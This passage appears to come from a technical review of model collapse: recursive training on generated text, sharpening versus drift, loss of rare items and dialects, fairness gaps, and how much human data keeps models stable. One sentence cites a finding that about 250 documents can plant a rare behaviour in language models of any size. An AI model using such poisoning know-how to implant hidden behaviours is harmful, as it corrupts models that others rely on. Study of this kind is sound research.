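| Passes over each answer | Sampling | Entropy left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Top-p, p = 0.95 | 40% |
| Two | Plain | 54% |
| One | Top-p, p = 0.95 | 79% |
| One | Plain | 101% |

A top-p of 0.95 discards all other tokens whenever one token has a probability of at least 95%. This was the case for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the same setting removed more alternatives as the model's predictions became more concentrated.

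The second pass did more harm than top-p. Training on half of the answers twice, for the same number of steps as one pass over all of them, left only 60% of the entropy, so the amount of training doesn't explain the effect. A better explanation is that each question had just one sampled answer. Under drift, variety is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, where M is the number of samples. With M = 1, a model that fitted its answer perfectly would lose all its variety on that question in one round, though a single light pass moves the model only part of the way there. Much of what Sumit and colleagues call sharpening is therefore probably drift in very small samples.

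The flat result with one pass and plain sampling comes from a single seed. The exam also used different questions from the training, so it couldn't measure the loss of particular trivia. The team repeated part of its confidence analysis on an 8-billion-parameter model, but not the comparison of training recipes.

*Break Step*, which tested the effect of reused random numbers, covers more model families. It used eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, including versions of StableLM, Qwen, SmolLM and IBM's Granite. Each model continued Wikipedia passages at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, and a fresh copy of that model then trained on a filtered half of the continuations. The main measure was the share of four-word sequences in the text that were unique.

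In seven of the models, this share fell to between 4.5% and 38% within three generations when every request used the same random seed in every generation. All seven stayed at 98% or above when each request had a separate seed. The rapid loss requires a seed that is shared between requests and repeated in every generation. StableLM-2-1.6B ended at 15% with a shared seed that never changed, but at about 96% when the shared seed changed in each generation.

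After three generations, replacing the faulty seed with separate seeds restored most of the collapsed StableLM model's variety, but 46% of its passages still opened with the phrase that had previously filled every passage.

A peer-reviewed experiment by Kazdan and colleagues, which fine-tuned the much larger Gemma-2-27B, appears to have had a related fault. Its script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time under one seeded configuration. In the data released for one generation, three quarters of the rows are texts that each appear 54 to 60 times. The duplicates don't show how much the fault affected the study's conclusions, but they make the experiment weaker evidence about how larger models behave.

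With separate seeds, five of the eight models changed slowly, and the perplexity of their text under a separate judge model rose by roughly 33% to 100% in three generations. The other three became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B was writing meaningless strings of words by the second generation, and by the third, 93% of its passages contained long runs of symbols. The two Qwen models increasingly wrote lists of words and switched between languages. The incoherent text scored as highly varied because nonsense rarely repeats a four-word sequence.

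### Where the results disagree

Perplexity rises in the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, but in the one by Guo and colleagues it falls from about 14 to under 3 for stories. The results differ because the first two teams tested their models on the original human text, which later generations predicted less well, while Guo and colleagues used perplexity to check how well each model fitted its training data. Generated text is easier to fit because it is more predictable. Both results are consistent with models moving away from human writing.

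The experiments also had different results for variety. It fell from the start in those that sampled at low temperatures. With plain sampling, Wang's models wrote more varied text for 25 generations, and GPT-2 did the same in the tests by Drayson and colleagues. Plain sampling lets through errors that a low temperature would suppress, and these errors raise measured variety. Xie and Hu list falling entropy and fewer distinct word sequences among the signs of collapse that developers can easily monitor. Monitoring these signs would reveal the sharpening in Guo's models but miss the nonsense from Granite and most of the decline in Wang's models.

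The hardest results to reconcile are both for Qwen3-1.7B, which kept its accuracy through five rounds for Sumit and colleagues but became incoherent within three generations in *Break Step*. The tasks were very different. Sumit and colleagues had the model give short answers to factual questions, which leave little room to drift off topic, and their exam didn't require any long writing. In *Break Step* the model wrote passages of up to 128 tokens, and training adjusted all of its parameters instead of a small added set.

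The *Break Step* models also generated text with penalties for repeating tokens, which Sumit's set-up didn't use. Such penalties push a model toward words to which it assigns low probability, and a stronger penalty doubled perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment. Nobody has rerun the *Break Step* chains without the penalties, which could well have contributed to the incoherence and would also have kept the variety scores high.

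Results also differ on whether it matters that each generation starts from its predecessor's weights. In *Break Step*, a StableLM chain that carried its weights forward looked much like one that restarted each time, at least for five generations. *SIGMA* (2026) compares the same two regimes over a longer run. With inherited weights, the model's probabilities became more concentrated, so sampling became steadily less random under the same decoding settings. Whole types of text began to disappear from around generation 20, too late for a five-generation experiment to detect.

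Larger models did not always degrade less. The larger of Wang's two models degraded more slowly, but in *Break Step* Granite-3.3-2B degraded severely while the smaller StableLM-2-1.6B only drifted. None of these experiments trained a model with a billion or more parameters from scratch on its predecessor's text.

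## Which rare cases are lost, and why average scores miss it

The tail of a corpus includes dialect words, passages in small languages, facts about little-known people and places, descriptions of minority groups, and unusual styles of writing. A model can lose any of these with hardly any change in its perplexity or exam scores, because both are averages dominated by common material.

### Rare in a corpus, common in a community

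In the drinks example, mate makes up only 1% of cups, but millions of people in Argentina and Uruguay drink it every day. If only one community uses an expression, then

share of corpus = community's share of corpus × expression's share of the community's text

An everyday expression might occur once in every 20,000 words. In a corpus of a billion words, a language that supplies half of the text will contain the expression about 25,000 times, while a community that supplies 100,000 words will use its own equivalent about five times. If each generation of text replaces the last and copying is perfect, the more common expression is almost certain to last ten generations, but the community's equivalent has a 42% chance of disappearing in that time.

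A large community can have a small share of the corpus if its members mostly speak rather than write, or publish where web crawlers don't reach. Selecting data for training can shrink that share further. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that choosing generated data by its closeness to a narrow reference set removes rare cases that fall outside that set.

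### How an average can rise while a group does worse

Suppose 95% of test questions concern a large group and 5% a small one. Then

average accuracy = 0.95 × accuracy on the large group + 0.05 × accuracy on the small group

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 80% | 82% |
| Small group | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 79.5% | 79.9% |

If a group makes up 5% of a test, the average score rises as long as that group loses less than 19 points for each point the rest gains. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 99 points. Perplexity can hide a loss in the same way. If it doubles from 20 to 40 on 5% of the tokens and falls from 20 to 19 on the rest, the overall perplexity improves to 19.7.

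Reporting the small group's score separately helps, but the test must be large enough. A group that makes up 5% of a 1,000-question test has only 50 questions, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

### Gender and occupation in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They first trained it on 27,752 short human-written biographies, spread equally across 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, the model wrote new biographies at a temperature of 0.9, and the next model trained on them. In some runs the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, and in others it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples.

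In the test, each model chose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, for a human-written biography it had not seen. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They then took the root mean square of these gaps, which gives large gaps extra weight.

| Training text | Starting weights each round | Gender gap, first to last | Accuracy, first to last |
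|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Previous model | 13.2 to 12.6 | 80.1% to 74.3% |
| Continuations | Previous model | 13.2 to 19.4 | 80.1% to 77.4% |
| Continuations | Original model | 13.2 to 17.9 | 80.1% to 78.0% |
| Whole biographies | Previous model | 13.2 to 13.5 | 80.1% to 71.7% |
| Whole biographies | Original model | 13.2 to 18.9 | 80.1% to 81.8% |

In the last row, average accuracy rose while the gap between men and women widened. The fourth row is an exception only at the end, because its gap rose to 18.8 in the second round before falling.

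Only about 9% of the nurses' biographies in the test set were by or about men. In the run on the second row, the model at first recognised female nurses 8.8 percentage points more often than male ones, and after five rounds this gap had grown to 42.8 points. Gaps widened in 20 of the 28 professions in that run, though the figures for single professions are noisy. In the run on the third row, the nurses' gap fell from 49.4 points to 11.7 in one round.

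Sampling at 0.9 probably contributed, since Taori and Hashimoto found that bias grows less when a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points in the human-only run, which is the best evidence that generated text caused the widening.

Proskurina and colleagues also conclude that fairness declines before general language ability, but their results support this less well. Perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the second row's run, but they measured it on each round's training text, which becomes easier to predict. Scores on MMLU, the general exam, fell by ten points in that run and by almost eight with human text alone. Other bias tests also gave conflicting results, with one score roughly doubling and another, which measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence, ending slightly below where it started.

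The biographies seem to have become more generic too. In one published example, a dietitian had studied the Mediterranean diet in Italy, taught Pilates and was raising four children as "foodies". By the third round, the dietitian in the model's version had trained at hospitals and was interested in obesity, diabetes and food allergies.

### Fairness feedback loops in images

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) followed groups through longer chains, using images instead of text. It used two datasets of digits, with the digits coloured red or green to create artificial groups, and two datasets of face photographs. In one experiment, each classifier learned from labels assigned by the previous one. Accuracy on the digits fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. On FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race and gender, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations.

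In a second experiment, each image generator also trained only on its predecessor's images. The third column below gives the generation at which those images stopped being useful for training a classifier.

| Dataset | Generations run | Images no longer useful | Change in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured handwritten digits | 40 | 15 | Colours stayed balanced; digits from 5 to 9 rose from 50% to about 80% |
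| Coloured house numbers | 40 | 5 | Green digits from 0 to 4 rose from 42% to 60% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 5–10 | 1–5 | Men fell from 42% to 0% |
| FairFace | 5–10 | 1–5 | Overall balance held, but the images deteriorated |

The most striking result is the complete loss of men from the generated CelebA faces, but men made up 42% of the original data, so they were not a rare group. A classifier assigned the gender labels, and it would have given every face the same label if the generated faces had merged into one blurry average. Part of the fall to zero may therefore have happened because the generator was failing in general.

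The generated images didn't always converge on the larger category. Slightly more than half of the original CelebA faces were labelled "attractive", yet the generated ones converged on "unattractive". The coloured handwritten digits converged on a shape like an 8, which happened to fall among the high digits and could be either colour. Which group is lost can therefore depend on what the degraded images look like, as well as on how common each group was.

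The researchers also graded each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones. By this measure, the digit classifiers had nearly 100% accuracy and almost perfect fairness, even as their performance on the original data declined. A developer whose test set comes from the same loop could make this mistake without noticing.

Fresh data can also under-represent a group. If a model works badly for some people, they may stop using it and contribute less to the next dataset. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by sampling the real half of the training data in proportion to the previous classifier's predictions. The real images slowed the decline but also carried the classifier's imbalance into the next round.

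Their proposed correction, STAR, adjusts the mix of examples in each training batch. It draws somewhat more images than the batch needs, sorts them by group and label, tries to fill an equal quota for each combination, and fills any remaining places at random. The researchers present it as a simple simulation of algorithmic reparation, the idea of using models to redress past discrimination.

STAR reduced unfairness in the classifier chains on three datasets but not on FairFace. When applied to the generators, it better preserved the balance of groups and labels on all four datasets, with some loss of accuracy.

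STAR only selects from what the generator still produces, so it can't do much for a very rare group and can't bring back one that has disappeared. Suppose a batch needs 100 images and STAR draws 125, the ratio used for most of the datasets. If there are four combinations, each has a quota of 25. A combination that makes up 5% of the output supplies only about six images, and images of common combinations fill most of the gap. Such shortages were part of the problem on FairFace, where the first generator already produced too few faces of most races. Selecting a small group's images more often may also expose them to more copying errors.

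### Why counting surviving categories can mislead

A category can keep its share of the output while its typical members disappear. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of T-shirts and bags, of which 20% were bags. Each round used 72 new real images and 56 images from the previous generator. The researchers added noise to the internal codes of the generated images before reusing them.

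The researchers used a fixed classifier to identify which images were bags. They counted a bag as typical if its score was at least the median for real bags that the classifier had identified correctly. By this standard, typical bags made up about 10% of the real images.

After six rounds, typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, or about 5.7% of all generated images. Counting bags, the rare category, would have missed this loss because the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags. The noise had turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier labelled as bags, and had made many typical bags less typical. Among the images returned for training, the noise raised the share labelled as bags from 21.8% to 24.0% on average and cut the share of typical bags from 6.5% to 2.8%.

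Without the added noise, typical bags kept 82% of their original share. The study is therefore better evidence that category counts can mislead than of how fast rare cases disappear in an ordinary loop. It also covers only one pair of objects and very small training sets.

Similarly, a language detector might keep labelling passages as Scots because they contain "wee" and "aye", long after most other Scots words and grammar had disappeared.

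### Measuring the tail

Tail coverage is the share of the original tail that still appears in the generated text, with each item weighted by how often people used it. The number of distinct outputs is simpler to calculate, because it needs no human text for comparison. Divergence compares the two whole distributions. A common version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where p is an item's share of human text and q its share of generated text. The table applies all three to the drinks, treating cocoa and mate as the tail.

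| 1,000 cups | Distinct drinks | Tail coverage | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text: 600 tea, 350 coffee, 40 cocoa, 10 mate | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| Tail cut: 632 tea, 368 coffee | 2 | 0% | infinite |
| Tail misspelled: 600 tea, 350 coffee, 40 "cocao", 10 "matte" | 4 | 0% | infinite |
| Tail thinned: 640 tea, 358 coffee, 1 cocoa, 1 mate | 4 | 100% | 0.12 |

The number of distinct drinks stays at four both when misspellings replace the tail and when the tail almost vanishes. Tail coverage detects the first change but not the second. Divergence detects every loss in the table, but it doesn't show which items are missing, and it becomes infinite if even one is absent. Swapping p and q gives only 0.05 for the second row, because the formula then weights each item by its share of the generated text. A developer who uses that version could miss the loss of an entire tail.

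Researchers can also measure how far generated passages are from human ones in meaning, as Proskurina and colleagues did for their biographies. At a temperature of 0.9, the vocabulary of the whole biographies was about as varied as that of human ones, but the whole biographies were further from human writing than the continuations were. Zhang and colleagues used a similar distance for images, and the noise raised it from 12.3 to 20.5 even though the number of bags held up.

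All of these measures need large samples. If a word's share is one in a million, a model that reproduces that share exactly will still omit the word from 90% of samples of 100,000 words. Asking the model directly what people in Uruguay drink takes less computation, but it doesn't measure how often the model mentions mate unprompted. A model may answer correctly and still almost never mention it otherwise, leaving few examples for the next model trained on its text.

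### Dialects, small languages and political slant

The experiments on biographies, faces and bags measured changes in what models produce or recognise, not harm to people. The gender gap would matter, for example, if an employer used such a model to screen job applicants, but that is an inference about how someone might use it.

The claim that dialects and small languages are harmed is also inferred from how rare items behave. The two probably face somewhat different risks. A dialect shares most of its contexts with the standard language, so its words often compete with more common ones, which sharpening favors. A small language has more contexts of its own. Once a passage has begun in Welsh, the most likely next word is usually Welsh too. Sharpening may therefore do less damage within such a passage, but a model could begin fewer of them, and drift would still remove words that appear only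 a few times.

Evidence from a single generation of models can't show that political slant grows as models train on earlier models' text. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) compared news articles by people with articles by language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat. The models' articles leaned left on average, and GPT-4's leaned furthest. These models are now old, and none of them had trained on the articles in the study.

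Whether such a lean grows depends on how it arises. Suppose half of the human-written articles lean left and half lean right, and each model multiplies the odds of a left-leaning article by 1.5. The share of left-leaning articles is 60% after one generation and 88% after five. If developers instead tune every model toward a 60% target, the share is also 60% after one generation but stays there.

*Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?* calls bias amplification an underexplored risk and cites research in which fine-tuning on biased text aligned models with particular ideologies. A slant could plausibly pass from one model to the next in this way. To find out whether it also grows, researchers have to retrain several generations and compare each one with the original human articles.

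## How much human text prevents the loss

How much human text a chain of models needs depends on what the developer wants to keep. If the original text stays in every training set, random errors remain bounded however many generations follow. A handful of new human samples per generation preserves most of the overall variety, but it can take thousands to keep a particular rare fact appearing in the models' output.

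### Keeping the original data

Under replacement, the squared error of a chain of regression models grows by the same amount every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyzed the same chain under accumulation. The first model trains on a batch of real examples. Each model then labels another batch of the same size, with fresh random noise added to the labels, and the next model trains on every batch so far.

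Let eₙ be the error of the nth model, which is a fit to the first n batches. That model labels the next batch, so a fit to the new batch alone would have error eₙ plus some new noise ν. All batches use the same inputs, so fitting them together simply averages the separate fits:

eₙ₊₁ = [n × eₙ + (eₙ + ν)] / (n + 1) = eₙ + ν/(n + 1)

All the earlier data dilutes the new noise. Squaring turns the factor 1/(n + 1) into 1/(n + 1)², and independent noise adds up, so

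expected squared error after n generations = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ × π²/6

where E₁ is the first model's error and π²/6 is about 1.64.

| Error relative to the first model | After 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replacement, with batches that grow each generation | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

In the middle row, each model trains on as many examples as under accumulation, but all of them come from the model just before it. More data therefore reduces the error a good deal, but the error stays bounded only if each model also trains on the old data.

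Accumulation leaves the first model's error in full, and later generations add smaller and smaller amounts to it. The bound also depends on the noise being random. If every generation adds an error b in the same direction, the total is b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows without limit but reaches only 2.9b after ten generations and 5.2b after a hundred. This is why low-temperature sampling keeps making a minority wording rarer even when the human text stays in the corpus.

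Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found a case of this slow growth with kernel density estimation, which models data by replacing each point with a small blur. When they chose the blur's width in the simplest way, the error could keep rising very slowly as data accumulated, but a more careful choice stopped the rise.

The loss of variance can also be calculated for a chain of bell curves, each fitted to samples from earlier ones. With 100 samples per generation, adding new samples to all the earlier data keeps at least 98.4% of the original variance on average, however many generations follow. If new samples replace the earlier data, a typical chain loses half its variance in about 68 generations.

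### Accumulation in trained models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data is therefore generated text too, and the experiment tests whether a chain of models stays close to its starting data. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, and this new data either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. The table shows the models' perplexity on held-out stories, calculated from their losses.

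| Model | 1st generation | 4th, accumulation | 4th, replacement | 10th, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | – |

When the team replaced the data but let the generated dataset grow as much as it would under accumulation, the small GPT-2 model reached 8.8 in the fourth generation. So the larger dataset explains part of the gap between 10.9 and 5.7, and the original stories explain the rest.

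Longer training probably accounts for much of the improvement in loss under accumulation, so the improvement does not show that the generated stories helped. Each model made one pass over its data, so the fourth model trained for four times as long as the first. The improvement was four times as large when the starting dataset was a fifth of the size, which left the first model less well trained.

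The strong sharpening at temperature 0.3 barely raised average perplexity as long as the original stories remained in the training data. But the experiment ran for only four generations, and average perplexity can stay nearly the same while the model loses rare cases.

An average like this can hide the loss of particular features, as the team's image experiment shows. The researchers trained a chain of image generators on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and added each generator's faces to the data. The error rose much more slowly than when new faces replaced the old data. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The model had almost stopped generating glasses, though it could still reproduce them accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

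Researchers disagree about what some of this evidence shows. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from an experiment on faces that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same chart as showing an error that levels off. They also cite an exception, found by Martínez and colleagues, in which image models deteriorated quickly under accumulation. That seems to have happened only when each new batch was twice as large as all the earlier data combined. Such a batch makes up two thirds of the corpus, so any systematic error enters at two thirds of its full strength every time, however much old data has accumulated.

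### Training on a fixed budget

Under full accumulation, each model trains on more text than the last, which a developer may not be able to afford. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which all the data stays in a pool, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. If each model adds as much text to the pool as the original dataset contained, only about 1% of the hundredth model's sample is original data.

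They tried this in five settings, including fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models and training small models on TinyStories. Error on real data was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it typically levelled off. For the simple task of estimating an average, the error approaches a limit of about 2.9 times the first model's error, compared with 1.64 times under full accumulation. The language-model results deserve less weight than the statistical ones because the team's released Gemma data contains heavily duplicated texts.

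Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, ran a harsher version with perfect copying and only ten samples per generation. When each model sampled from the output of all its predecessors, one of 100 chains narrowed to a single token within 500 generations. When each model sampled only from its most recent few predecessors, every chain eventually narrowed to a single token. A developer who trains on recent web crawls and discards old ones would be closer to the case where every chain narrowed.

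### New human text in every generation

Gilestro calculated how much variety a steady supply of new human text maintains. In each generation, a perfect copier trains on n samples from its predecessor and m new samples of human text. H measures variety as the chance that two randomly picked items differ, and H* is its value for human text.

Suppose m is much smaller than n. Drift removes about 1/n of the diversity each generation. A random pair of items includes a new human sample with a probability of about 2m/n, and such a pair differs, on average, as often as two items of human text. Diversity stops changing when the loss equals the gain:

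H/n = (2m/n) × (H* − H), so H = H* × 2m/(2m + 1)

The amount of human text needed doesn't depend on the size of the generated batch. Doubling the batch halves the human share, but it also halves the drift that the human text has to offset. One new human sample per generation therefore keeps two thirds of the original diversity, and ten keep 95%, whether the model adds a thousand generated samples or a billion. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from becoming too inbred, whatever its size.

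The exact formula, which also covers larger human shares, is H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²), and Gilestro's simulations matched it to within 0.5%. The curve has no threshold above which a chain becomes safe, so any minimum percentage of human data depends on how much diversity one is willing to lose.

### The cost of keeping one rare item

H hardly registers rare items, so the formula is no guide to whether any one of them survives. An item with frequency p in human text appears at least once among m new samples with probability

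1 − (1 − p)ᵐ ≈ 1 − exp(−mp)

| New human samples per generation | Diversity kept | Chance that a one-in-10,000 item appears among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 99.998% | 95% |

Ten human-written samples per generation are plenty for overall diversity, but an item that occurs once in 10,000 samples would appear among them only about once every thousand generations. Supplying it roughly once per generation takes 10,000 human-written samples. That is only the minimum for keeping the item in the model's text all the time, because a single copy can disappear when the model generates the next batch.

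For a language model, only samples from the right context count toward the ten thousand, so collecting them can take far more text. If "a cup of mate" appears once in a billion words, a developer needs a billion new human-written words per generation for a 63% chance of including it at least once. A rare fact about a little-known person could require even more.

Developers need less human text if they choose it to cover the rare cases they want to keep. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and gave two chains the same amount of real data. The chain whose real data all came from one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while the chain whose data was spread over all ten kept 7%. A developer who wants a model to retain Welsh idioms should therefore add Welsh text, since more English text would do little to preserve them.

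Research on data poisoning supports counting the copies of a rare case rather than their percentage of the training data. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents were enough to plant a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

The share of human text can still affect average quality. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on many mixtures of real, human-collected answers and generated ones. The number of real examples on its own explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and the real share explained 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand generated ones helped. With more, generated data almost always hurt, and purely real datasets beat mixed ones that contained ten times as many real examples.

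### When a small generated share limits progress

That last result resembles the lasting extra error that *Strong Model Collapse* found in mixed data. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises that finding as showing that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. This seems to contradict the encouraging results about accumulation and about ten samples per generation.

A simple example helps. Suppose a developer estimates an average from N samples, and a share g of them comes from a model whose own average is wrong by b. The generated samples pull the estimate off by g × b, so

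expected squared error ≈ σ²/N + (g × b)²

where σ² is the variance of a single sample. More data shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. If b is a tenth of σ and 10% of the data is generated, the second term matches the first at 10,000 samples. If only 0.1% is generated, that takes 100 million. A tiny generated share does almost no harm to a small project, but it limits what a developer can gain from an enormous dataset.

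The actual theorem concerns regression with many inputs, where model size also matters. According to *Context Collapse*, generated data tends to harm larger models more, up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly.

The example also assumes that the generator never gets better. If b stays the same, no amount of extra data removes the floor. But in a loop with fresh human text, each new model can be better than the last and generate better text.

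### Mixed text that keeps arriving

Two papers from 2026 analyse that case. In both, each round adds a batch of mixed text to all the earlier text, and the learner cannot tell which parts people wrote. Let h be the human share of every new batch and e the latest model's error. If the model fits its corpus perfectly, the new batch has an average error of (1 − h) × e, and averaging it with the t − 1 earlier batches gives

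new error = [(t − 1) × e + (1 − h) × e] / t = e × (1 − h/t)

Over many rounds, the error falls to zero in proportion to 1/tʰ, though possibly very slowly. When h is above a half, the error falls only as fast as ordinary sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/√t.

| Human share of new text | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 4 times as many |
| 20% | 32 times as many |
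| 10% | 1,024 times as many |
| 0% | it never halves |

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern holds for estimating an average, up to constant factors. When the human share is zero, its formula gives the familiar π²/6. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) proves a matching guarantee for a much wider class of models. There, the exponent is the smaller of the human share and the rate at which the model would learn from purely human data.

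Wang, Niu and Li present this as a positive result, and it is one, since the models approach the truth despite the contamination. But with 10% human text, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many generations, so the guarantee offers little improvement within the number of generations that any developer will train.

Their experiment on text was more encouraging. They fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds, starting each round from the previous round's weights and training on about a million tokens. In separate runs, all, 10% or none of those tokens came from Wikipedia, and the previous round's model generated the rest. With no human text after the start, variety fell almost to zero and perplexity on human text rose. With 10% human text, variety held up and perplexity kept falling. Some of that drop in perplexity must come from fine-tuning, since the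 model saw about 100,000 new Wikipedia tokens every round. The paper acknowledges that the usual training objective for language models falls outside the theorem's assumptions. The team also measured variety by counting distinct short sequences, which reveals little about particular rare items.

The quality of the human text limits the guarantee. If the new text always under-represents a dialect, successive models converge on the same under-representation. If developers gradually correct the bias, the models improve too, but only as fast as the slowest of learning, the supply of human text, and the correction itself.

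Training on a previous model's output can harm classification more than averaging. Amin and colleagues studied a learner that divides points on a line at whichever cut-off makes the fewest mistakes on its training data. When more than half of the new labels came from the previous model, this learner could stop improving. Roughly speaking, if a model is wrong about some cases and supplies most of the labels for them, most of those labels are wrong, and the next model learns the same error. They also constructed algorithms that keep learning at any level of contamination below 100%, but without considering how much computation they need.

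Knowing which text is human would help. With no new human data, a learner that used only the original batch would have an error of 1, compared with 1.64 for one that averaged everything. In *Model Non-Collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) studied estimating frequencies with fresh real samples at every stage. They found that the advantage of knowing each sample's source can grow even when the chain avoids collapse.

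### Conditions for a stable chain

A developer might instead keep one fixed set of original text and mix it with the latest model's output to train each new model. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved that a chain of models trained this way avoids collapse if the first model is close enough to the real data and real data makes up a large enough share of the mix, according to Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

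The share of original text needed depends on how much the model amplifies the errors it inherits. Suppose a model trained only on generated text would multiply its inherited error by 1.1. If 20% of the text is original, the factor falls to about 0.88, and the error levels off. If only 5% is original, the factor is about 1.05, and the error grows. A better model that amplifies errors less could need a smaller share.

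Seddik and colleagues set a stricter requirement in their analysis of perfect copying with a fixed number of original samples in every generation. They wrote that the amount of generated data should be "exponentially smaller" than the amount of real data to keep later models close to the first. Few realistic mixtures of the two would meet that condition.

The condition is sufficient, but they do not show that it is necessary, and it appears far too strict. It comes from an upper bound that grows very quickly with the amount of generated text. A direct calculation for the same copying model shows that the expected squared distance from the first model levels off at no more than about H/(2N), however much generated text each generation adds. That is half the error the first model already had from learning on N samples.

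The paper's formula for diversity supports the same conclusion. When generated text vastly outnumbers the N original human samples, long-run diversity is (2N − 2)/(2N + 1) of the human level. For 100 original samples this is 98.5%, slightly below the 99.5% that 100 new human samples per generation would give. For ten samples the gap is wider, at 86% compared with 95%. A fixed set preserves less diversity because it never supplies anything it did not contain at the start.

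Models that learn from one another need reliable data, but they can get it indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* finds that a model trained entirely on another model's output avoids collapse if that other model has stable sources. But a model with one good source still collapses if it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output, because it inherits that model's growing error.

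### One outside data point

In June 2026, several news outlets reported that a single piece of real data could prevent collapse. Caswell (2026) wrote in *The internet is full of AI slop* that even tiny amounts of human data may stop AI from degrading itself. The reports covered *Lost in Retraining*, a study by Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi that *Physical Review Letters* had published that spring.

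The study concerns exponential families, a group of probability distributions that includes the bell curve and, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, the odds of a coin landing on heads. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* reports that the team showed that standard training on a model's own output always leads to collapse for these distributions. Adding one data point from outside this training loop prevents collapse, as does giving the model a prior belief, for instance from earlier knowledge.

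Gilestro's formula makes this result less surprising, because in it one new sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity. The sample has to be new each time. If a perfect copier reuses the same sample every generation, long-run diversity is zero under Seddik and colleagues' formula, because that item slowly takes over. For example, if the one retained cup were mate, every cup would eventually be mate.

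Preventing collapse in this sense keeps the distribution from shrinking to a point, but rare items can still disappear. One new sample per generation would include a one-in-10,000 item only about once in 10,000 generations. Matteo Marsili, a co-author of the paper, called the process "simple and stylised" in an article from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste. The finding helps explain why complete isolation is so damaging, but developers can't use it to determine how much human text a language model needs.

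### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from asking different questions of similar chains. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Take a chain that estimates an average, or the frequency of an item, and keeps all its data for 100 generations without any new human text:

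| Question | Answer after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Has the error stayed bounded? | Yes, at 1.63 times the first model's |
| Is the model as good as one trained on that much human data? | No, its error is about 163 times as large |
| Is every original item still in the corpus? | Yes |
| Has an item that people used once kept its share? | Not reliably; the share is typically off by about 80% |
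| Has an item that people used 50 times kept its share? | Roughly; it is typically off by about 11% |

The same chain has collapsed under the second definition but not the first. Neither definition seems wrong. The first matters to a developer who worries that models will become useless, and the second matters to one who hopes that a hundred times more text will make a model much better.

The answers in the table also assume plain sampling and perfect fitting. With sharpening, rare items stay in the corpus under accumulation, but the model writes them less and less often, as happened with the glasses. New human text can hold their share above zero, though below the human level. In the example of a 10% wording and a temperature of 0.9, the wording settles at about 3.5% of the model's output under replacement if each generation's training text includes 20% new human text, and at less than 1%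 if it includes 5%.

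## Filtering and checking generated text before training

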